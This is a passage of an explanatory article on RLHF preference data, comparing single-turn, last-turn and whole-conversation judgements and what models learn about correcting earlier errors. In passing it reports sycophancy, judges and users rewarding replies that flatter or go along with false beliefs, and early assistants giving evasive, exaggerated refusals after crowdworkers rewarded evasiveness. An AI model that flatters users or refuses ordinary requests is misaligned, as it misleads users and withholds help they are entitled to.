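# Single-turn and multi-turn preference data in RLHF, and what models learn from each about their own errors

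## Preference data and the unit being judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of its outputs is better. Accounts of RLHF usually describe one prompt and one reply, but people talk to assistants over many messages, and an error in one reply can carry over into the next. How much of the conversation the judges saw, and which part of it they were judging, may affect whether a model learns to notice such an error, acknowledge it or leave it uncorrected.

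### From choices to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models as the standard one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes that recipe. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single numerical score for any prompt and reply.

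The last step trains the model that writes the replies, called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible reply. The policy answered prompts from another set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limited this shift, because a policy optimized too hard for the score produces replies that score well but that people do not like. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

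What links the choices to the scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A score gap of 1.0 means that a judge should pick the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, and a gap of 2.0 means 88%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, as Lambert points out. A score therefore predicts how the people or machines that did the judging would judge an option against others, not whether the option is correct.

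The reward model is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. A probability of 73% gives a loss of 0.31, while 27% gives a loss of 1.31 and a larger correction to the parameters.

The procedure fits the judges' choices, including their mistakes. If 60 judges in 100 pick a reply with a hidden error because they did not check it, the best-fitting score gap is about 0.4 in favour of the faulty reply, and the policy will move towards replies like it. Judges often disagree even when they have detailed instructions. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task.

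The judge can be a person or an AI model. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and one by a strong AI model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. This difference could matter for errors in a conversation, because a person may miss an error once and catch it the next time, whereas an AI judge that overlooks a certain kind of error will tend to miss it every time. Some preference pairs are made without a judge. *TurnWise* (2026) took the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, for instance GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

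*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with how far each reply's probability has moved from its probability under a frozen starting model.

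### Four things a judge can compare

In the standard set-up, a training episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The reply does not affect which prompt comes next, so the policy never receives a user's reaction to what it has just written. The Bradley–Terry formula does not require this set-up, because A and B can be any two things a judge can compare. In work on conversations, they are of four kinds.

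A turn is one message by one party, and an exchange is a user turn and the assistant turn that answers it. The prefix is the dialogue up to the model's reply.

An isolated comparison, which is "single-turn" data in the strict sense, pairs two replies to one prompt with no earlier dialogue. In a last-turn comparison, the judge chooses between two replies that continue the same earlier dialogue. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, describe this as the standard way of collecting preferences, in which annotators receive a conversation history and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn.

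They propose double-turn preferences, in which the judge still evaluates one reply, but only after seeing the user's answer to it and the assistant's next reply. They designed this method for clarifying questions, which look incomplete next to a direct answer until the judge sees the better answer that the question led to.

Finally, a whole-conversation comparison is a choice between two complete dialogues that may differ at every turn. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) train on such comparisons in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Both dialogues start from the same initial context, and the only information the learning algorithm receives about the pair is which dialogue the judge preferred.

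*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, represents a dialogue as a sequence q1, r1, q2, r2, ..., qT, rT, where each q is what the model has to respond to and each r is its response. In this notation, an isolated comparison compares two versions of r1 given q1. A last-turn comparison compares two versions of rT, with everything before it held fixed. A double-turn preference compares two versions of an earlier response, judged with the next q and r in view, and a whole-conversation comparison compares two entire sequences. Judges can make isolated and last-turn comparisons from a fixed set of transcripts. The other two need a conversation that continued after the reply, with a person or a program acting as the user.

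Researchers use these names inconsistently, especially "multi-turn data." Lambert uses the phrase for conversations with several related prompts and notes that judges normally state a preference only on the final turn, so the data consists of last-turn comparisons. In *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for conversations, Li, Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that most pairs in widely used datasets are either single-turn or differ only in the final turn. They argue that such pairs give too little information about a conversation as a whole, and they build pairs that differ across several turns. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), by contrast, uses "multi-turn preference optimization" to mean learning from preferences over entire conversations.

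"Single-turn" is nearly as ambiguous. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses "single-turn RL" for a set-up in which the policy writes one response to an existing conversation history and a reward model scores it. The same transcript can therefore count as multi-turn data in one paper and be used for single-turn training in another. It is more useful to describe a dataset by which turns were free to differ between the two options.

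### One arithmetic slip, judged four ways

Suppose a user buying 14 chairs at $23 each asks an assistant for the total, and the assistant answers $312 instead of $322. The user doesn't notice the error and asks how much each person owes if four people split the bill. The assistant can divide the wrong total by 4 and answer $78, or it can explain that the earlier total was wrong and that each person owes $80.50.

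| Unit of judgement | The two options, in this example | What the judge can see of the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated comparison | A first reply of $312 or a first reply of $322 | The slip, but nothing that came of it |
| Last-turn comparison | After the $312 reply: "$78 each", or "$80.50 each" with a correction | The slip, in the shared prefix, and two ways of dealing with it |
| Double-turn preference | A first reply of $312 or of $322, each shown with the user's follow-up and the assistant's next reply | The slip and its effect on the next answer |
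| Whole-conversation comparison | Two complete dialogues, for instance one where the slip stands to the end and one where the assistant corrects it | The slip, every later use of it, and any correction |

A judge who makes the isolated comparison and does the multiplication will choose $322. Choices like this can teach a policy to make fewer slips. They cannot teach it what to do about a slip in an earlier turn, because neither option has an earlier turn to go back to. (A long reply can contain a mistake and its correction, so isolated comparisons may still reward self-correction within a single reply.)

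In principle, the last-turn comparison is well suited to teaching correction, because both options inherit the same error and the judge chooses between them only on how the assistant handled it. But the judge has to recheck an earlier reply that they weren't asked to judge. The $78 answer is correct as a division, shorter, and exactly what the user asked for, so a judge who trusts the earlier total has reason to prefer it. The reward model will then learn that building on the error is the better behaviour. The contrast also arises only when the prefix contains an error and one of the two candidates corrects it. It also matters who wrote the prefix, since another model's errors may not resemble the policy's own (a case of covariate shift).

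A double-turn preference label applies to the first reply. If the assistant then says $78, the judge sees the harm and marks the $312 reply down. If the assistant instead corrects itself, both paths end at $80.50, and a judge who looks only at the end of the conversation has no reason to prefer the reply that was right from the start. Zhang and colleagues judged by whether the final answer matched what the user wanted. In their method, only a clarifying question leads to another exchange, and a direct answer is judged as given, so applying the method to an arithmetic error would go beyond what they tested.

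Comparing whole conversations shows the judge the most context but gives the policy the least specific feedback. If the dialogue with the correction wins, the label does not record whether the correction was the reason. A dialogue with no slip would presumably beat both of the others, and training on that preference would push the policy towards getting the first total right without necessarily making it more likely to correct a wrong one. Working out how much each turn contributed to the verdict is the problem of credit assignment. Judges can also miss an error that is visible in the conversation. Li and colleagues note that comparing two long conversations, which may differ only subtly over many turns, takes people far more time and effort than comparing two replies.

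### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on language models can work without preferences when a program can test the answer. Developers can then drop the reward model and reward the model for passing the test, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from the reply and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the test is usually whether the code runs correctly on known cases. A request to explain opportunity cost has no such test, so developers still need judgements of clarity and helpfulness.

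In the example of the chairs, a program could look for 80.50 in the second reply. It would reject $78 however fluent the reply was, and its verdict would not depend on anyone rereading the first reply. But it would give the same reward to an open correction and to an answer of "$80.50 each" that does not mention the earlier mistake. A careful judge could see that the unexplained answer leaves the user with two conflicting figures and no idea which to trust. Rubrics fall between the two kinds of reward. They are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, which an AI judge uses to grade each reply. A rubric for this case could include whether the assistant told the user about the mistake.

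Developers often combine these signals. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, mixed automatically checked problems with general preference reward models. The distinction still matters for error correction because some experiments on whether models can learn to correct themselves reward only a correct final answer. Those experiments test what a model can learn when no wrong answer is rewarded, but a model trained on preferences learns from judges who sometimes overlook mistakes.

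## How comparisons are collected

Which mistakes judges overlook depends partly on how the comparisons were collected. Who writes the prompts affects which errors appear in the data at all. In a dialogue, so does the choice of which reply the next message follows.

### Single prompts

The contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT worked mostly on prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. The contractors wrote the rest themselves. They had to infer what a customer wanted from the text alone, and the researchers asked them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training data but last in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from a more lenient standard of truth than the researchers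 later used to test the policy.

UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, used GPT-4 instead of human judges to score the replies to each prompt. Its makers then paired the highest-scoring reply with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of such a dataset. GPT-4 picked the better reply in 86.0% of cases on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

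### Live dialogues

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons during running conversations. A crowdworker typed a request, and the interface showed two replies, from one model or from two. The crowdworker picked the more helpful and honest reply and marked how strongly they preferred it. That reply joined the dialogue, and the crowdworker wrote the next message and compared two new replies. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and all but the first were last-turn comparisons. The researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

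The helpfulness data came in three batches: 44,000 comparisons from an early model, 52,000 from a system that usually used a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) to pick its replies from 16 candidates, and 22,000 from RLHF models that the researchers updated about once a week. Crowdworkers produced another 44,000 comparisons in a separate red-teaming task, in which they tried to provoke harmful replies.

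Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers for the quality and variety of their writing, not for the accuracy of their choices. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts much, and crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Clicking a link takes less effort than checking most claims, so crowdworkers probably missed many subtler errors too. When the researchers judged a sample of the reply pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

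Meta used a similar procedure on a larger scale. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the model, and marked their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta gathered over 1.4 million comparisons this way, in weekly batches. Before each round of tuning, it collected fresh comparisons from its latest models, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of replies it has not seen. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators held whole dialogues with the models and compared two replies at every turn. Meta then split each dialogue into one example per turn, with the earlier dialogue as part of the prompt.

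### Trees and recorded conversations

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers built conversation trees instead of single dialogues. Each tree starts from one prompt and branches wherever a message has several replies. Volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, replied as the user and ranked the assistant's replies as separate tasks, so different people added to the same tree one message at a time. An algorithm merged several volunteers' rankings into one order. People wrote nearly all the messages, including the assistant's, so the mistakes in these dialogues are mostly human ones and may not resemble those of a language model.

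HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025, takes its user messages from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of chats with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues did not want any text by ChatGPT in the dataset, so they had other models write new versions of the assistant's earlier replies. Two different models then answered the last message, and three to five annotators compared the answers, each giving a short written reason. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers.

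Replacing the earlier replies probably affects what the dataset can teach about errors, though this is an inference from the procedure. A user who wrote "No, the total should be 322" was reacting to a mistake by ChatGPT. In the new version, the same message may follow a reply with the correct total or a different mistake. Annotators, who saw only the new version, would then be judging two models' responses to a complaint that no longer fits. Such responses are poor examples of a model admitting a real error.

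### Feedback from users

Companies also collect preferences from people using their products. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website for comparing models, does the same and lets visitors declare a tie. Lambert notes that companies may train on such votes or use them only to compare models. He reproduces a pair he received from ChatGPT in which the answers were almost identical in content, so a vote between them would have provided little information.

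With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the user rates a single reply as good or bad. Some training methods can use these ratings without turning them into pairs. Because there is no alternative reply, the conversation continues with whatever the assistant said, including its errors. Thumbs ratings therefore come from conversations where mistakes occur as often as they do in ordinary use. However, users may not know that an answer is wrong, and they may reward agreement or flattery.

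The table covers the datasets whose own papers describe the procedure.

| Dataset | Unit judged | Who writes the prompts | What continues the dialogue | Average length | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Isolated comparisons, from rankings of 4 to 9 replies | Mostly OpenAI's customers, some contractors | Nothing | One prompt | 33,000 prompts |
| Anthropic helpfulness, Bai and colleagues | Last-turn comparison | The judge | The more helpful reply | About 4 comparisons per conversation | 118,000 comparisons |
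| Anthropic red-teaming, Bai and colleagues | Last-turn comparison | The judge | The more harmful reply | About 4 comparisons per conversation | 44,000 comparisons |
| *Llama 2* | Last-turn comparison | The judge | Not specified in the account of the procedure | 3.9 turns | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Last-turn comparison | The judge | In dialogues with tools, the chosen or edited message | 3.8 turns | Percentages only |
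| OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues | Ranking of replies to the same message | Volunteers | Several replies, in separate branches | 8.4 messages per complete tree | 10,968 complete trees |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Last-turn comparison | Users of ChatGPT, in recorded chats | A newly generated reply that nobody compared | 3.5 turns of context | 40,476 comparisons |

The lengths are only roughly comparable. In Meta's figures for Llama 2, a "turn" is a whole exchange, since datasets with one prompt and one reply average 1.0 turns. Wang and colleagues count only the turns before the replies being compared.

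### Which reply continues the dialogue

When judges state a preference at every turn, the conversation traditionally continues with the reply they chose, according to Lambert. This is convenient for the person having the conversation, but it also tends to remove mistakes from the later context. That is an inference from the procedure, not a measured result, but some arithmetic gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that each candidate reply contains an error with probability e, independently of the other, and that a judge who sees one faulty and one sound reply picks the sound one with probability d. The reply that stays in the dialogue then contains an error with probability

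e² + 2e(1 − e)(1 − d)

If a fifth of all replies contain an error and judges pick a correct reply over a faulty one 90% of the time, 7.2% of the replies that continue the conversation contain an error. If judges cannot see the error and choose at random, the rate stays at 20%. If the faulty reply reads better and judges pick the correct one only 40% of the time, the rate rises to 23.2%.

So the mistakes that survive will mostly be of two kinds: those the judge failed to notice and those that both candidates made. Both candidates are more likely to share an error if they come from the same model, which is one reason to draw them from different models, as Meta did. Meta's safety data show how often a choice can fail to remove a fault. In 35% of the safety comparisons for *Llama 2*, both replies were unsafe, and in 18% only the preferred one was safe. (Many of these prompts were attempts to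 provoke unsafe replies, so the share would be lower in ordinary conversations.)

Last-turn comparisons can teach a model to correct its errors only if the earlier turns contain an error. Continuing each conversation with the better reply makes obvious errors rare in those turns. A deployed model will still make them at the full rate, because its users normally see just one reply rather than the better of two. The errors that remain in the data are often ones the judge has already missed, and in a live dialogue the same person judges the next pair. The judge might notice the mistake if a candidate openly corrects it, but has no reason to look back if both candidates build on it or if the correction looks like an unexplained change of answer.

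In Anthropic's red-teaming task, crowdworkers instead picked the more harmful reply, and the dialogue continued with it. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that crowdworkers could fully explore how a model could be tricked, but later came to see it as a problem for training. Helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. In the arithmetic above, continuing with the reply the judge considers worse would raise the error rate in the prefix from 20% to about 33%.

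Such data was not good at teaching a model to recover from its own bad replies, even though many of the dialogues contain them. Bai and colleagues explain that, after the first exchange, the data contained no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request, such as explaining why it was harmful or trying to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". Models could learn from the data what to avoid but not what to do instead, and a bare refusal was enough to score well. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, adds that an objectionable question could leave the assistant stuck in evasive replies for the rest of the conversation, and attributes this to crowdworkers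 having rewarded evasiveness.

Bai and colleagues recommend that others continue the dialogue with the better reply. For harmful requests, that would supply the missing examples but bring back the shortage of faulty prefixes. Collectors could avoid this trade-off by having the judge mark the better reply while the system sometimes continues with the other one. OpenAssistant's trees allow something like this, because several replies to the same message can each have a continuation. Early versions of Bai and colleagues' task also confused some crowdworkers by asking them to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply, which often led to errors in the data.

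### Whether the prompt writer should be the judge

Lambert asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should also compare the replies, a question he credits to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The worry is sycophancy, because someone whose question rests on a false belief may well prefer the reply that goes along with it. A person with no stake in the question is more likely to prefer the reply that corrects the belief.

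Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, who judged replies to customers' prompts without any other context, might misread what the customers had intended. Bai and colleagues instead had the writers judge the replies themselves. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held more interesting discussions with the models would also be better judges, but did not test this directly.

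In a dialogue, the choice also affects whether mistakes are noticed. A prompt writer who accepted the wrong total in the chairs example has probably already built the next question on it. Someone reading the conversation for the first time has a fresh chance to notice the slip. If a single reader misses such a slip 40% of the time, two independent readers would both miss it only 16% of the time, but one person judging twice may still miss it almost 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a second judge would be most useful for errors in earlier turns.

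Lambert objects that collecting multi-turn data is not really feasible if the prompt writer cannot judge the replies. The conversation has to go on in real time, and the writer would have to wait after every message for someone else to choose a reply. Two of the datasets avoid this wait. OpenAssistant splits the work into separate tasks that volunteers can do at any time, but the next user message may come from someone who never had the original question. HelpSteer3-Preference uses conversations that have already taken place, so its users cannot react to the replies the dataset shows them receiving.

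### Whether judges may edit replies

Judges can fix an error that appears in both candidate replies if they can edit the replies as well as choose between them. Anthropic gave some of its crowdworkers this option while collecting the last batch of helpfulness data. When a crowdworker edited a reply, the researchers stored the edited version as preferred over the original, in place of the comparison between the two model replies. These edited comparisons made up less than 10% of that batch.

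Meta made editing a regular step for Llama 3. After choosing a reply, annotators could improve it themselves or tell the model what was wrong and have it revise its own answer. Some prompts therefore had three replies, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. All three are ranked as replies to the same prompt, so the example leaves out any criticism that led the model to revise its answer. A model trained on it learns to prefer the improved answer from the start, but not how to revise an answer after being told it was wrong.

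*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, for dialogues in which the model uses tools such as web search, a code interpreter or a calculator, Meta collected judgements on each message instead of each complete turn. The annotator chose between two messages or, if both had major problems, edited one, and the dialogue continued from the chosen or edited message. By the reasoning above, this removes even more of the assistant's own mistakes from the later context, including those that both candidates share. Unhelpful tool results remain, because annotators could not edit what a tool returned and Meta deliberately gathered cases in which a tool call did not give a satisfying answer. These dialogues are thus better suited to teaching a model to recover from a bad search result than from its own bad reasoning.

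### Why people seldom compare whole conversations

In all of these datasets, people judge individual replies or messages. Li and colleagues call human comparison of long conversations prohibitively expensive, and part of the reason is the amount of reading. In Meta's data for Llama 2, prompts averaged about 31 tokens (words or parts of words) and replies about 234. At those lengths, a judge in a live dialogue of four exchanges reads eight replies to make four choices, or roughly 470 tokens per comparison. Someone comparing two finished dialogues of the same length reads roughly 2,100 tokens for one comparison, about four and a half times as much. This estimate leaves out the time the live judge spends writing messages, which would narrow the gap, and the effort of remembering one conversation while reading the other, which would widen it.

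Even ordinary preference data are costly. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. Delivery typically takes six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out much of the early data because of quality problems. Live dialogues also require the developer to keep the models running for the annotators. Comparing two whole conversations would require someone to play the user twice, and a person who has already seen the answer won't ask the same questions in the same way again. Bai and colleagues relied on choices between single replies even to rank entire models. Crowdworkers made these choices while chatting with two models at once.

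It is also unclear how reliable people would be. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers review one another's conversations, rating both the individual choices and the conversation as a whole. Agreement between writer and reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Replies were harder to choose between in more sophisticated conversations, so crowdworkers who took on difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. The topic, the crowdworker's writing and the quality of the model all affected the rating, and the researchers could not easily separate their effects.

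Indirect evidence suggests that choices between replies do not become much noisier as a dialogue goes on. Anthropic's preference models predicted crowdworkers' choices slightly better at the first exchange than later, but after that their accuracy hardly changed. If people had chosen more and more at random, the accuracy should have kept falling. Predictable choices can still be wrong, however, for example if crowdworkers consistently trust an incorrect total from earlier in the dialogue.

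The agreement figures for HelpSteer3-Preference look much better. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but they calculated it after filtering. From each set of three to five judgements they kept the three that agreed most, and they dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. This filter removes careless judgements, but it can also remove the judgement of the only annotator who checked. Suppose that four of five annotators slightly prefer a reply with a hidden arithmetic mistake, while the fifth does the sum and marks the other reply as much better. The filter removes the fifth judgement as an outlier. If there are only three annotators and two of them miss the mistake, the filter drops the whole comparison.

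Researchers who want judgements of whole conversations have mostly used AI models, either to judge the conversations or to write pairs in which one is deliberately worse. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five language models compared pairs of complete dialogues on ten specific criteria and overall, and could call a pair even. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and kept it only if all five judges gave consistent answers. This guards against a preference for whichever dialogue comes first, but it probably also discards pairs in which a mistake was hard to spot.

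## Training on the latest reply with the earlier dialogue as context

Developers usually treat the earlier turns of a dialogue as one long prompt, no matter who wrote them, and train the policy only on the newest reply. This lets them apply single-prompt methods to dialogues unchanged, but it also limits what a model can learn from a conversation in which it has made a mistake.

### Unrolling and masking

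Developers "unroll" a dialogue by turning it into several training items. Each item has one assistant reply, or a pair of competing replies, with all the earlier dialogue as the prompt and no later turns. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes turning a conversation with n assistant messages into n preference samples. Each sample contains the full history up to one assistant message, which a model then regenerates.

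The conversation about the chairs would yield two comparisons. In the first, judges would choose between the two totals. In the second, they would choose between the two answers about splitting the bill, with the $312 reply as part of the prompt. In a dialogue of ten exchanges, a mistake in the first reply would be an option in the first comparison and part of the prompt in the other nine. If judges compare only the replies to the final message, which Lambert describes as the normal case, the mistake appears only in the prompt.

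Developers also mask the earlier turns from the loss. The model still reads them, but training does not make them more or less probable. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter describes two common choices for the stage before RLHF, where the model imitates written examples. Developers can train on the final reply only, or they can mask just the user's messages and train on every assistant reply. A model that imitates every assistant reply in the corrected conversation learns to write the mistaken $312 as well as to correct it, while a model that imitates only the final reply learns just the correction.

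When the two transcripts in a DPO pair share a prefix, masking the prefix doesn't change the result. A transcript's log-probability is the log-probability of the prefix plus that of the reply given the prefix. DPO subtracts one transcript's log-probability from the other's, so the prefix term cancels. The subtraction also cancels any part of the reward that depends only on the prefix.

### What comparisons with a shared prefix leave out

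Suppose that the reward for giving reply y after prefix p has two parts:

r(p, y) = g(p) + h(p, y)

Here g(p) is how good it is to have reached this point in the conversation, and h(p, y) is how good the reply is from there. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is then

sigmoid([g(p) + h(p, A)] − [g(p) + h(p, B)]) = sigmoid(h(p, A) − h(p, B))

The g terms cancel, so last-turn comparisons contain no information about whether reaching the prefix was good, no matter how many a developer collects.

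Rafailov and colleagues state in their DPO paper that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This is harmless for isolated prompts, since the policy has no influence on what people ask it. In a dialogue, however, the policy does influence the prompt, because its earlier replies are part of it.

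The table shows two reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well. The numbers are invented.

| Second reply | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After $312: "$78 each" | 0 | 5 |
| After $312: "$80.50 each" with a correction | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| After $322: "$78 each" | 0 | 0 |
| After $322: "$80.50 each" | 3 | 3 |

Both models predict that judges will choose the correction 82% of the time after the wrong total, and "$80.50 each" 95% of the time after the right one. But model 2 scores every reply after the wrong total above every reply in the conversation with the right total. A real reward model probably wouldn't score replies this way, because it generalizes from one prefix to another, but no judgement in the data rules it out. Model 2's scores would do no harm in ordinary last-turn training, which only compares replies to the same prefix, but they would if a developer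 added them up over a dialogue or used them to rank whole conversations.

Collecting a preference at every turn partly fixes this. The first item then compares $312 with $322 directly, so it trains the policy to avoid the error even though the second item does not. But the strength of that training signal depends on how many judges notice the error, not on how much damage it does. If nine judges in ten choose $322, the best-fitting score gap is about 2.2, whether the user is splitting a restaurant bill or about to sign a contract.

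Some qualities of a reply also only matter later. Suppose that both candidates get the total wrong, but one says "$312" and the other says "14 × $23 = $312". The second makes it easier for the user to catch the mistake in the next message. A judge who looks at the first exchange alone may see two equally wrong answers and choose the shorter one. (Zhang and colleagues' concern about clarifying questions is similar, since their benefit also comes a turn later.)

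### Practising on someone else's mistakes

A second problem is that the prefixes come from conversations that another model conducted. A policy trained on the last replies of these recorded dialogues learns to answer in them, but in use it has to answer in conversations that it has conducted itself. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this mismatch, which is called covariate shift, and introduces REFUEL, a training method that generates its prefixes with the current policy.

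The candidate replies can come from the current policy even when the prefix does not. Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely, for data from the current family of models, so a dataset can count as on-policy even if the latest version of the model wrote none of the earlier turns. Meta and Anthropic reduced the mismatch by collecting live dialogues with recent models, but many datasets rely on text from elsewhere. *EngGPT2* took the prompts for its preference data, including the conversation history, from examples the model had already been trained to imitate. *TurnWise* trained Olmo 3 7B on preference pairs whose replies all came from GPT or Qwen models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports adding synthetic multi-turn conversations to the model's preference data as well.

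For learning to correct errors, the mismatch probably matters most when the prefix contains a mistake. A model may easily detect an error it would never have made. Its own errors come from gaps in its knowledge or reasoning, and the same gaps can keep it from detecting them. Training a policy to correct a weaker model's arithmetic therefore does not necessarily train it to correct its own. Gao and colleagues go further and treat covariate shift as central to models' failure to correct themselves in mathematics.

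Their argument draws on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell gave the standard analysis in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in situations that the expert gets into. If it could always return to such situations, it would make about Tε mistakes over T steps. But a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the learner has no example to follow. In the worst case, every later step is also a mistake, and the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of T.

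A model might get 2% of its replies wrong when the conversation so far is sound. If it recovers after each mistake, it averages 0.2 wrong replies in a ten-reply conversation and 0.4 in a twenty-reply one. If every reply after the first mistake is also wrong, the averages are 1.0 and 3.7.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the resulting situations, and adds the answers to the training data. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Recovery is quick when an assistant can correct a wrong total in one message, but not when the user has already paid the bill.

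In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues adapted this idea to language models that fix software bugs. They first compared vector representations of attempts by a weaker "student" model and a stronger "expert" model, and found that the mismatch between them, called covariate shift, worsened as an attempt went on. They then let the student begin each task and the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one case, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it before the expert took over and fixed it.

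Lauffer and colleagues kept only the attempts that passed the software's tests and trained the student on the expert's turns, masking the student's. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, students with 7 and 32 billion parameters solved 14% and 13% more problems than after training on attempts by the expert alone. Training on the student's own turns could make it much worse, even if the attempt had succeeded, because the student also learned to repeat useless actions. These results support both the claim that a model benefits from starting in the middle of its own mistakes and the claim that masking keeps it from learning to repeat them. However, the student was trained by imitation with automatic tests, not on preferences, and no user was present to object to a wrong answer or accept it.

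Evidence from dialogue is more mixed. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the quadratic bound to dialogue. It compares reinforcement learning on recorded dialogue histories with training on histories that a small model, Gemma-3-4B, produced by talking to a simulated user. On a mathematics tutoring task, accuracy was 82.3% before training, 85.0% with recorded histories and 89.3% with the model's own. On a document editing task, the score was 32.2 before training, 33.8 with recorded histories and only 26.1 with the model's own.

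Wang and colleagues blame simulated users that accept wrong answers too readily. Their results improved to 91.5% and 34.6 when they trained the simulator to behave more realistically, using examples from a larger language model rather than from people. Replacing recorded prefixes with the model's own thus removes one mismatch but can introduce another, because the simulated user's messages are also part of the prefix.

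The bound is weaker evidence than the experiments. It limits how far the trained policy's total reward can rise above or fall below that of the policy that produced the recorded data. It does not show that training on fixed histories makes a model worse, and such training helped in the tutoring task.

### When choosing the best next reply is enough

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, interpret RLHF in a way that justifies optimizing one reply at a time. In a task with several steps, an agent should normally maximize the total reward over all of them. Developers of chat models, however, learn what they call a reward function and then choose each reply as if nothing came after it. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained, though they acknowledge that it has produced some of the most capable models.

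Each step here is a whole reply, and the 2023 version of the paper warns against confusing steps with tokens. Models do write a reply one token at a time, and many training algorithms treat that as a sequence of decisions, but the user responds only once the reply is complete.

Their solution is that the learned score may not be a reward at all. It requires three definitions:

- V*(p), the value of a prefix, is the total reward to expect from there on if the assistant always replies in the best possible way.
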